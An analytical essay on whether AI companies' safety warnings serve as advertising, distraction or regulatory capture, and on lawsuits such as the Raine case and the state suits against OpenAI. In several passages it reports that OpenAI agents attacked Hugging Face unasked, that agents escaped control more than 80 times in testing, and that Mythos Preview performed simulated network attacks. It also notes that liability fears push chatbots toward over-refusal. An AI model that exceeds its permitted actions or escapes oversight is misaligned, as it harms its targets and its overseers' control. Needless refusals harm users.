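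Critics, including Khlaaf, complained that Anthropic had made dramatic claims without the evidence that outsiders needed to judge them. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement, for example, how often the model reported flaws that didn't exist. A tool that finds a thousand real flaws among a million false alarms would be nearly useless. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details of unfixed flaws, since publishing them would have helped attackers. Instead it published cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from its written descriptions of the flaws. Once Anthropic publishes a description, anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the flaw is serious.

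The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) supplied some of the missing evidence. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes hacking puzzles in which the model had to find a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic. It failed to complete a second simulation, based on industrial equipment. AISI then tested a newer version, which completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

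AISI cautioned that its simulated networks had no defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI also didn't check the thousands of flaws that Anthropic said the model had found.

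Some people argued that Mythos Preview wasn't noticeably better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined scores from several cybersecurity tests and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. It said part of the confusion arose because Mythos Preview had two versions and the partners received the stronger one.

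The law firm CMS argues sensibly in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that there could be "some truth" in the idea of a publicity stunt, since such claims make customers keen to have the model, but that it would be "naïve and dangerous" to brush the warnings aside. AISI's results refute the suggestion that Mythos Preview's hacking ability was mostly hype. They don't refute the charge that the warnings were advertising, and in one way they strengthen it, because a claim is better advertising when a government laboratory has partly confirmed it.

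By October, Anthropic was offering a newer version, Claude Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualified for one of three levels of access. This is consistent with its statement in April that it eventually hoped to offer such models widely once it had better safeguards, but also with a plan to create demand by making people wait.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts on X. According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), Coxon said he had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that both were more focused on beating competitors than on safety. He wrote that they were "gambling with our lives" and that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100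 million people overnight.

Coxon added that this was "not a marketing stunt", and his accusation would be an odd way to advertise Anthropic, the company he was leaving. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

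Four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies to slow down, for two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. Second, in the Hugging Face break-in, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

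Amodei's plan had three steps. Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it, as Anthropic has since done with METR. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they improve their models. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Companies could keep training models under the plan, and Amodei said that progress would "still seem fast". He also mentioned that critics had accused Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture because of its warnings.

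Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the proposal. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 23 September Altman told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable and called for global standards. Amodei also spoke at the UN, where he and Altman warned that people could lose control of AI or that dangerous users could get hold of it, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (ABC News, 2026). The Trump administration rejected global oversight.

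The 27 September Associated Press analysis in which Shoker appeared examined what the companies had to gain. ABC News pointed to the approaching midterm elections and to the money that both companies and their investors stood to make from selling shares to the public. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the AP that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. The companies had also treated Coxon's post as a chance to present themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed new capital. Anthropic responded that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

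The timing was convenient, but the events Amodei cited were also recent, and Coxon, who no longer worked for Anthropic, had chosen the date of the first warning. The analysis contained no internal document or former insider's account to show that either company had timed its warnings to suit investors. It did show that both had plenty to gain, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought this mattered even if Amodei's concern was genuine. Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. It had just made a profit for two quarters in a row and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. For Karpf, the important question was whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

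### Scott Alexander's reply

In October, the blogger Scott Alexander responded to all three charges in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He called them "clearly false" and gave three reasons: experts outside the companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Alexander isn't neutral, since he helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI may destroy humanity. His argument is still worth examining because it's the most direct answer the critics have had.

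Alexander's evidence about independent experts begins with a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power for humanity, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both began warning the public in 2023. They are two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on the methods behind modern AI. The third, Yann LeCun, isn't worried, and Alexander points out that LeCun is the only one of the three who now runs an AI company.

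Several people also left companies at a cost to themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and Coxon probably gave up millions in Anthropic shares. Their warnings are harder to dismiss as mere talk because they put their own money at stake.

Alexander's evidence shows that the companies didn't invent the fear. It doesn't quite show that outsiders are "just as" worried, because he gives no comparable figures for people inside the companies. Hinton is also an awkward example of an unaffiliated expert, since he worked at Google until he resigned to speak freely.

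Experts also don't agree that extinction is the most urgent problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three kinds of AI risk concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with only 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. The two surveys are compatible, because people can fear extinction in the long run and still give these answers about a five-year period. But an expert who worries about the centralisation of power might be more suspicious of AI companies than reassured by them. One expert quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) thought the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not an evil AI.

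A larger problem is that independent agreement can help show that a warning is true, but not why a company repeats it. A burglar alarm company may quote accurate crime figures that the police confirm, and still be quoting them to sell alarms.

Alexander's historical evidence is about motive, and it's strong for Amodei. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology, Amodei took part in a debate about the risk of superintelligence that survives as a 62-page transcript. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said in a podcast that he mainly worked on safety and hoped to get AI developers to cooperate instead of racing, which is close to what he proposed in September 2026. It's very unlikely that he made up his fears to help with a share sale 13 years later.

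Altman's case is less clear. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By May he was discussing with Musk whether to start an AI laboratory, so the timing doesn't rule out that he was already considering one when he wrote the post.

The same history also shows why one leader's beliefs don't determine what a company does. Alexander quotes a New Yorker account of Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley presented a plan to avoid an arms race by forming a coalition of laboratories. He recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" According to Alexander, Amodei led a faction that put safety first, Brockman led one that put business first, and Brockman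 usually won. When a company's leaders are divided this way, it can issue a warning that some of them believe and others support because it is useful to the business.

Long-held beliefs don't explain the timing or volume of the warnings either. Amodei answers that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about their dangers. That is a plausible reason for speaking up in 2026, but an outsider who doubts it can point out that he also had much more to lose from a slowdown in 2023, when Anthropic was behind OpenAI.

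Good evidence supports Alexander's last claim, that frightening people would be a foolish way to sell a product. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* reports that several AI executives privately fear a movement to ban AI. Their warnings encourage voters to demand regulation, and in November 2026 campaigners quoted company leaders' warnings in a lawsuit that sought to halt the development of the most advanced models. A company that wanted to show how powerful its model is could instead publish the model's scores in mathematics or medicine.

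The companies' paid advertising also differs from their warnings. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they were about empowerment and efficiency. They show people using AI to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. The companies' marketing departments therefore probably don't think that warning about extinction sells subscriptions.

But companies sell to investors as well as consumers. Axios argues that describing AI as immensely powerful and dangerous supports the idea that only a few companies can build it safely, which is a poor message for the public but an effective one for raising money. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive whom Axios quotes, said on a conference call that the warnings were partly fundraising, partly self-justification and "probably a little part ego, too". Others said that the executives might simply be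 honest. Serazio's version of the advertising charge could be true without a deliberate plot to frighten the public, which would indeed be foolish. The warnings would work as advertising if people who heard that AI was dangerous concluded that it was powerful.

Alexander's reply is therefore a good answer to anyone who thinks the companies made up the danger, but it doesn't show that the warnings bring them no commercial benefit. A sincere warning may bring more benefit than a cynical one because people are more likely to believe it.

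### Do the warnings distract people from present harms?

The distraction charge is older than the current warnings. In 2023, the journal Nature published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial as saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Researchers can test the charge, because it predicts that people who hear about extinction will care less about problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

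Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential threat, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The headlines were real, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

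In the first and third experiments, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential and immediate harms. In the second and third, they rated how likely each kind of harm was and how serious it would be. Reading about existential threats made people think AI was more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't make them think AI was less capable of causing immediate harms, and in the first experiment it made them think AI was slightly more capable of causing those too. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

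In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for testing many hypotheses, which makes chance findings more likely. The effect disappeared in the third experiment, which repeated the test with more people.

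This is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge. The experiments were large, the researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, and they repeated the main tests. But five headlines are much less exposure than months of news coverage. Participants could also rate every risk highly, whereas newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, notes that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction affects which problems receive money, expertise and regulators' attention. Shoker's complaint is mostly about this effect.

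The evidence on institutions is more argument than measurement. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the steps the charge depends on. If talk of existential risk and investment in AI rose together, the talk might have attracted the investment, but ChatGPT's success could also explain both. Even if the talk did bring in money, critics would still have to show that the money drew attention away from present harms. The paper accepts that discussion of existential risk could be distracting if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet, and openly plays down current problems.

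Amodei's September essay doesn't fit that description well. The analysis in which Shoker appears lists "uncontrolled hacking incidents" among the subjects that talk of extinction pushes aside, but Amodei based much of his case for slowing down on one such incident. The essay covers agents that escape human control in detail. It covers Shoker's other examples less, with very little on AI in warfare or the electricity that data centres use.

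Talk of extinction may be a poor way for companies to move people to act, if that is their aim. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about existential risk hadn't produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and don't see how the danger relates to their own lives. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. This gives the distraction charge some indirect support, because a company that wanted to avoid public pressure would be better off if people discussed extinction than if they discussed their jobs. But the finding is also evidence against the idea that extinction takes up so much of the public's attention that people ignore everything else.

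### Do the companies want rules that favour them?

Regulatory capture can happen even when a rule is good. Suppose every developer must pay $10 million for an outside safety review. That adds 1% to the cost for a company that spends $1 billion on training a model, but 50% for a start-up that spends $20 million. The large company might support the rule because it's worried about safety, because the rule would keep the start-up out, or for both reasons.

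The companies that warn most about AI's dangers have a mixed record on actual bills. If their warnings were part of a regulatory capture strategy, we would expect them to support strict laws with costs that small rivals can't bear.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Asked for changes, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Opposed it |
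| Proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws (2025, removed by the Senate) | Opposed the ban | Had asked the White House for relief from state laws |
| California's SB 53 (2025, now law) | Endorsed it shortly before it passed | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead |

SB 1047 is the hardest case to reconcile with Sacks's charge. The bill would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Small companies would rarely have trained such a model, so the burden would have fallen mainly on large ones. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should deal with such risks, but no such federal law existed. Only a year earlier, Altman had asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models.

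*AIs and alignment with human values* repeats the common complaint that OpenAI lobbied for lighter regulation while publicly calling for more. The complaint goes back to documents that Time magazine published in 2023, which showed OpenAI telling EU officials that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. That may have been a fair point about GPT-3, but the lobbying also suggests that OpenAI supported regulation in general more than the specific rules that would have applied to it.

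This looks more like ordinary corporate resistance to regulation than an attempt to shut out small competitors. Critics who think the warnings are insincere can still cite it as evidence, because a company that believed its own warnings should have been keener on binding rules.

Anthropic's record fits its warnings better. It endorsed SB 53 when other leading developers didn't, and Amodei argued publicly against the federal ban on state laws. But it helped weaken SB 1047 before giving it lukewarm approval. Among other things, it wanted the state to have less power to act before harm occurred, and it opposed creating a new agency to enforce the law. Anthropic said companies should be free to work out which precautions were effective. A critic could reasonably call this a milder kind of capture, in which a company accepts a law after helping to remove the parts it likes least.

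SB 53, the bill that Anthropic endorsed, is also light. According to CMS, it requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It doesn't forbid them to release a dangerous model, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which CMS calls "hardly a major disincentive". Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A law like this does little to keep start-ups out, and requires little of Anthropic that it wasn't already doing voluntarily. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises Alexander's estimate that safety regulation would add at most 1 to 2% to the cost of training a model. If that's right, such regulation adds too little cost to protect the leading companies from competition.

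OpenAI's president and Anthropic have also funded opposite sides of the political argument over AI regulation. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that campaigns against state-by-state regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brockman was spending his own money, not OpenAI's, but the opposing donations still make it hard to see the two companies as partners in a scheme to bring in regulation through fear.

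The charge of regulatory capture is stronger against Amodei's proposal for coordinated limits on AI progress, because the leading companies would help decide how fast everyone may go. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law exists to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back. He also writes that pacing would let the leading developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He sees this as making the plan realistic, since no company would have to fall behind by being careful, but a smaller competitor could take it as a promise that the leaders will stay ahead.

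Whether a limit would protect the leading companies depends on whom it covers and who sets it. A limit on only the most powerful models would slow the leaders and let others catch up, whereas a limit on everyone would preserve the current order. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed what Anthropic had already done voluntarily to follow them. Anthropic would give up almost nothing by supporting a bill that merely wrote those practices into law. Lobbying for a law that let a regulator block the release of its next model would be much better evidence of its sincerity.

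## Do safety measures protect users or shield the company from lawsuits?

Many safety measures protect both users and the company, because preventing an injury also prevents the lawsuit over it. The clearest exceptions are written disclaimers, such as terms of use that tell people not to rely on a chatbot's answers, which may help a company in court even if nobody reads them. Critics suspect that companies also use warnings, usage policies, age checks and refusals as legal protection, so they can later say they did what they could or that the user broke the rules.

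The suspicion that safety measures shield companies from lawsuits has some basis. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI listed protecting itself from legal harm as one of its goals, and the next month it cited its terms of use in its defence against a lawsuit by a family whose son had died. But opponents have also used companies' safety statements against them. By the end of 2026, ten American states had sued OpenAI, most of them mainly for calling its product safe.

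### The law on careless companies and false claims

People who sue an AI company over an injury in the United States usually claim negligence, product liability or both. Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula: a party is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of an injury multiplied by the resulting loss. Suppose a filter would cost a chatbot company $5 million a year and prevent four injuries, each worth $2 million in damages. Leaving it out would be careless by this formula, because the company would save $5 million but cause $8 million in harm. Judges and juries rarely have such figures, but they weigh the same factors and also ask whether the company could have foreseen the harm.

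Under product liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a dangerous defect even if it was careful. The defect can be an unsafe design or a missing warning. A manufacturer must warn about dangers it knew of or should have discovered, unless they are obvious. A warning generally doesn't excuse a design the manufacturer could reasonably have made safer, so a notice under the text box that ChatGPT can make mistakes offers little legal protection by itself.

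Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, go ahead and treated the app as a product for her claims about its design. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide the case. In another Florida case, over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

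Consumer-protection law is about what a company says. Every state bans deceptive business practices, and many courts use some version of the federal test, under which a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect their choices. State prosecutors usually don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone was hurt. But courts excuse vague boasts, which lawyers call puffery, because a reasonable consumer wouldn't rely on them.

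These rules can apply to much more than advertisements. In 2002, California's Supreme Court ruled that a campaigner could sue Nike over press releases and letters defending working conditions at its suppliers' factories. The court reasoned that Nike was making factual claims about its own business to people who might buy its shoes. An AI company's blog post about how it tests its models could plausibly be treated the same way.

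### The Raine case and ChatGPT's teen protections

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. On 4 August, before his family sued, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would remind people to take breaks during long sessions and said it was working on better ways to detect distress.

His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking, and that no one had intervened even though OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Their claims included defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They sought damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to verify users' ages and give parents controls.

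OpenAI admitted in a post the same day that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It also said that parental controls were coming, and on 2 September it promised them within a month. On 16 September, the day Matthew Raine testified to a US Senate committee, OpenAI said it was building a system to estimate users' ages.

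OpenAI released the parental controls on 29 September. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, and switch off features such as voice and memory. Linking the accounts automatically reduced the amount of graphic and sexual content the teenager saw, and OpenAI could alert parents to signs of serious distress. Parents couldn't read the conversations, and a teenager could avoid the controls by opening another account. OpenAI began to roll out age prediction in January 2026, and in August it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations.

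In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on self-harm before their son's death, citing the Model Spec among their evidence. OpenAI had earlier instructed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, but in the 2024 Spec it instructed the chatbot to stay in the conversation, listen and point the user to help. OpenAI could defend that change, since a chatbot that breaks off may leave someone in a crisis with nobody to talk to. But the family could make the allegation only because OpenAI had published its rules.

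OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk for years before he used it, and that the complaint quoted his conversations selectively. It also said that he had broken its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or evading its safeguards. The family's lawyer objected that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT as it was designed to work.

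OpenAI's use of its parental consent rule as a defence in court is the best evidence for the critics' charge. The rule did little to protect Adam because OpenAI didn't verify ages when he used ChatGPT. Still, a defendant's lawyers will raise almost any available argument, so the filing shows that the terms were useful to OpenAI but not why the company wrote them.

The Raines' case doesn't appear to have reached a verdict. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that California courts have combined many of the private suits against OpenAI into one coordinated proceeding.

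### What the timing proves

OpenAI launched parental controls almost three years after it released ChatGPT and five weeks after the Raines sued. This timing makes it hard to argue that such controls were technically impossible earlier, and it suggests that outside pressure sped up their release.

The lawsuit may not have been the pressure that led OpenAI to act. On 5 September, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to chatbots. They had unusual influence because OpenAI needed them not to block its restructuring. Six days later, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they protected children. California's legislature was also finishing a law on companion chatbots. The death itself might have moved OpenAI's staff to act even if nobody had sued. The announcement of 4 August shows that some work on users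 in distress was already under way. The Raines' lawyers may be able to obtain internal plans from the summer of 2025, which would show whether parental controls were part of that work.

In California, as in federal courts, an injured person generally can't use a company's later safety improvement to prove the company was negligent. Without this rule, companies would hesitate to fix a danger while being sued over it. But California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the rule doesn't cover strict product liability, which applies even to careful manufacturers. The Raines could therefore try to use the parental controls to show that a safer design was possible, but not to show that OpenAI was negligent for lacking them earlier.

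### States sue over the word "safe"

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. Its complaint begins with a screenshot of OpenAI's page on parental controls and the phrase "Built with safety in mind", according to News From The States. The first numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is "Not so." OpenAI had introduced the parental controls soon after an earlier lawsuit, and Florida was now using them in its case against the company. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence and strict liability, and notes that Florida cites Adam Raine's death. Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC, a privacy group that supports the suit.

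On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit against OpenAI in a coordinated action. Bernard and Hendrix, who compared the complaints, found that the main charge was that OpenAI had claimed without basis, especially to parents, that its harmful products were safe. The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and help with violence and suicide. Iowa added a count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

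The states also accuse OpenAI of creating a façade of safety. Their examples include its nonprofit status, the age ratings of 12 and 13 that it gave its app, and its unfulfilled pledge to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety research. In a consumer lawsuit, a misleading claim has to matter to the consumer. The computing pledge is therefore weak evidence, since few parents can have chosen ChatGPT because of it. The age ratings are much better evidence because parents use them to decide whether a child may have the app.

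OpenAI could call "built with safety in mind" puffery, or say that it truthfully describes what the designers were thinking about. Prosecutors can answer that the phrase appeared on a page for worried parents, who had good reason to take it seriously.

The penalties could be large. Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation from OpenAI and a pause in testing advanced models, according to Stan's *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026). If a court counted 100,000 misled users as separate violations, the penalty would be $1 billion. Nebraska's attorney general has also sued, accusing OpenAI of breaking two consumer-protection laws and a state code for online services that children use, according to his office's announcement in KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026).

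OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that "no system can be perfect". It said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies, as reported in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the states' allegations may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens. The states doubt that the newer version is less dangerous.

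Prosecutors have motives too. Most state attorneys general are elected, and these eight sued less than three weeks before the midterm elections. They had also seen nearly every state reach an $18 billion settlement with Meta in August over teenagers' use of social media. That settlement included stronger child-safety measures. As with the companies, self-interest doesn't make the prosecutors' claims false.

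California's suit, filed in November, relies on more specific statements. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while failing to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. If the state can prove this, OpenAI will have difficulty calling its assurances puffery, because they described particular precautions.

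OpenAI's warnings may have made it look responsible in public, but California also uses them as evidence of negligence. It argues that the attack was foreseeable because the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks "for nearly a decade".

### A lawsuit built on the companies' warnings

On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. As evidence, they cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that the technology might one day wipe out humanity. They argue in the complaint that companies in other industries can't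 treat making unsafe products as "inevitable".

The nonprofits' case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges five unlawful practices, including developing AGI or superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly. When the groups sued, no court had ruled on the claims and none of the companies had responded.

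The groups face at least two obstacles. First, private parties can use this law only if they lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court made that easier in 2023 by ruling that an organisation may qualify if it had to divert staff time and other resources to respond to a threat. The second obstacle is harder. An executive's statement that future AI could kill everyone is good evidence that the company foresaw a danger, but it doesn't show that training today's models breaks any law. Judges may also hesitate to halt a whole industry's research when Congress hasn't done so.

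Even if the suit fails, it gives anyone who sees warnings as publicity with no downside a reason to consider the legal risk. The groups sued only two months after the warnings of September 2026. Candid remarks carry a similar risk. When Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced her suit, she quoted Altman's remark to Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers. She answered, "we refuse to accept that" (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

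Companies can also be sued for slowing down. In September, an antitrust suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A company that slows down alone is unlikely to face such a suit, because antitrust law mainly concerns agreements between rivals. But the leading companies say they can't risk slowing down alone.

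### What companies learn to write down

In October 2025, while the Raines' case was under way, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also reported that its updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version.

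OpenAI's lawyers can cite these figures to show that the company looked for the problem, measured it and made progress. An injured family's lawyers can use the same figures to show that OpenAI knew how many vulnerable people were using ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT still gave the wrong kind of answer in 9% of the company's own hard cases.

A company that avoids testing so that it can claim ignorance has a poor defence when competitors are running the tests, because the law covers dangers it should have discovered as well as those it knew about. In a 2024 report for RAND on American liability law, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded that developers who fall short of the industry's leading safety practices may greatly increase their exposure to liability. On that view, each company that publishes a careful test makes it legally riskier for the others to skip it.

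Keeping the results secret gives a company only limited protection, because the other side in a lawsuit can usually demand internal documents. The results may then look worse for having been hidden. In its suit, California complains that OpenAI refused to give investigators full details of its incidents and sent them "self-serving blog posts" instead. The state also says OpenAI admitted to it that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of event, but prosecutors have an obvious reason to ask about the difference.

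Lawyers have the most influence over wording. "We take safety seriously" is almost impossible to disprove, whereas "we monitor every agent during testing" is false if one agent goes unmonitored, so a cautious lawyer will prefer the vaguer sentence. This may partly explain why companies write freely about shared responsibility but say little about who is accountable for harm, and why OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk without giving a number.

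Vague promises don't help customers tell which companies are careful. Lawyers dislike exact promises because a company can be penalized under consumer-protection law for breaking them, but that risk can also make the promises more believable. Suppose a reputation for care is worth 10 to any company, and a false claim about testing brings a penalty of 20. A careless company that makes the claim has a 60% chance of getting caught, so it should expect to lose 12, which is more than the reputation is worth. A careful company has perhaps a 5% chance of a penalty through an honest mistake, so it should expect to lose only 1, and the claim is still well worth making. The threat of a lawsuit therefore makes the claim credible, but only if courts punish careless companies much more often than careful ones. If every disclosed fault leads to a suit, careful companies will make vague promises too.

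### When a legal motive makes a safeguard better

A company that adds a safeguard because it fears a lawsuit is doing what liability law is meant to make it do. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in 2024 for using liability to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. He wants developers to pay for the dangers they create, so that they have a financial reason to look for precautions nobody has thought to require. On this view, the problem is that companies often don't fear lawsuits enough.

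The $5 million filter, for example, prevents $8 million of harm a year. If only one in four injured people sues and wins, installing it saves the company just $2 million in damages, so the company has no financial reason to do so. If courts made the company pay four times the damages in the cases it lost, its expected bill would again match the harm. Weil proposes extra damages of this kind when a company causes a limited injury but could easily have caused a catastrophe, because nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

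If a chatbot company thinks only about lawsuits, it will also refuse too many requests, because it may have to pay for a harmful answer but will rarely have to pay for withholding a helpful one. Someone who needs to know whether two medicines are safe together may get a phone number rather than an answer. Refusals like these can protect the company at the user's expense, as many annoyed users suspect.

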